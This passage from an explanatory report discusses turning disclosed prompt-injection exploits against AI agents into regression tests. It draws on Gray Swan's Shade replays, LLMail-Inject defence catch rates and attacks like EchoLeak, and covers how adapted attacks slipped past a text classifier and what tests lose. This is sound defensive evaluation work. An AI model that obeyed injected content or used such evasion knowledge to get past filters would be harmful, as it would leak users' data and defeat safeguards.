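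Reddy and Gujral recommend turning every discovered failure into a test in a regression suite, a set of tests that developers run before each release to make sure old faults haven't come back. The vendor of a hosted agent is best placed to do this because it can keep the vulnerable version, the real filters and the exact settings from the day of the report.

AI laboratories have published very little about whether they turn disclosed exploits into rerunnable tests. Anthropic's system cards give results on Gray Swan's tests, but those tests aren't a list of flaws that outsiders reported to Anthropic. A researcher who reports an attack usually can't find out whether the vendor tests later versions against it.

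Gray Swan provides the best-documented route from outside attackers to developers' tests. The company trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its contests, and developers then have Shade test their models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one such test. Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants and replayed each one up to the point where the agent would read something an outsider could have written. Shade then supplied an attack, and the Beam model continued the session.

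The report warns that replaying a session on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour and that Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so comparisons between models need caution. The test draws on general techniques rather than individual reports, so even if Beam resisted all 85 attacks, that wouldn't show that it resisted any particular exploit from a conference.

The second phase of LLMail-Inject is a rare public example of defenders learning from one round of attacks and then facing another. After the first phase, the organisers updated several defences and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and close variations on them. In the second phase, nobody got past all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers later reran individual defences on attacks from both phases, and the table shows the share each one caught. TaskTracker looks for changes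 in a model's internal activity when the model reads outside text.

| Defence | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Microsoft's text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with the Phi-4 model | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The updated text classifier beat the original on both sets of attacks. A vendor that tested it only on first-phase attacks would have seen an improvement of more than seven percentage points. But the second-phase attacks were harder for it to recognise, and it caught fewer than half of them, a lower rate than the original had achieved on the first phase. TaskTracker did better on the second phase than on the first, so a defence doesn't always become less effective when attackers adapt.

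Abdelnabi and colleagues made several changes at once, so they can't tell which one strengthened the combined defences. They say they couldn't have run a separate contest for each change. A vendor could at least test each change separately against the attacks it has saved before combining them.

Tests of agents also need different pass marks from ordinary regression tests, which a program either passes or fails. If a suite has 200 old attacks and each still has a 1% chance of working on the new version, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A vendor that required every attack to fail would therefore block most releases. It needs to run each attack many times and set a maximum success rate for each, with lower rates for attacks that do more damage.

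Reddy and Gujral also suggest using the failures as training data, which conflicts with using them as tests. A model trained on an attack may recognise its wording without learning to resist the general method. The vendor could train on some reports and keep others for testing, but several reports may describe almost the same attack. The LLMail-Inject organisers suggest splitting their data by team and phase, so that one team's variations don't end up in both the training and test sets.

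A private suite would also leave out whatever the vendor doesn't consider a flaw. After Mindgard's report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each declined to change how their coding agents trust project folders, so they would have little reason to write a test that their products fail by design.

### What gets lost in conversion

A disclosed exploit involves a particular product with particular permissions, and sometimes a particular user action. The table shows what happens to each of these when someone turns the exploit into a test. The last row describes what a vendor could do, because vendors publish so little about their actual practice.

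| Route | Hosted products | Permissions | The user's part | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt open-source software | Left out | Set by the researchers | Mostly missing | The flaws were already public |
| Attacks from contests | Real models inside invented products | Invented accounts and tools | A fixed request | Lost for LLMail-Inject, partly kept by Gray Swan |
| Stand-ins | Imitated | Mock services | A fixed request | Kept if the scenarios stay private |
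| Vendor's regression suite | Could use the real product | Could match customers' settings | Could include approval prompts | Lost if the vendor also trains on the attacks |

Permissions largely determine how much damage an attack can do. A rebuilt test might contain one secret file, and the verifier checks whether the attacker obtained it. This shows whether data can get out, but the harm at a real company would depend on how many files the employee's account can open. Testers could run the same attack with several sets of permissions, but they would have to guess which set is typical unless companies told them.

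The user's behavior is harder to reproduce. EchoLeak worked only when an employee asked Copilot for something, and Manifold's severity rating for the flaw in Claude for Chrome depended on whether the user had switched off approval. A script can send the same request every time and click "yes" or "no", but researchers would need to study real users to learn how often they would approve the action. Gray Swan's concealment rule partially substitutes for such a study because it excludes many attacks that an attentive user would notice afterwards.

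Some attacks also span several conversations, such as the one on Copilot's memory that Chang and colleagues classified. The Gray Swan competition gave the model only one turn, so such an attack couldn't have counted. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest multi-step attacks for future work.

Attacks stop being novel once developers have seen them and can prepare for them. Dziemian and colleagues say they will try to update the benchmark every quarter with new attacks from further competitions. Their results suggest that contestants wouldn't quickly run out of ideas. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off by the end. The competition paid $40,000 in prizes for 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each, although that doesn't include the cost of designing the scenarios, running the models or judging the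 results.
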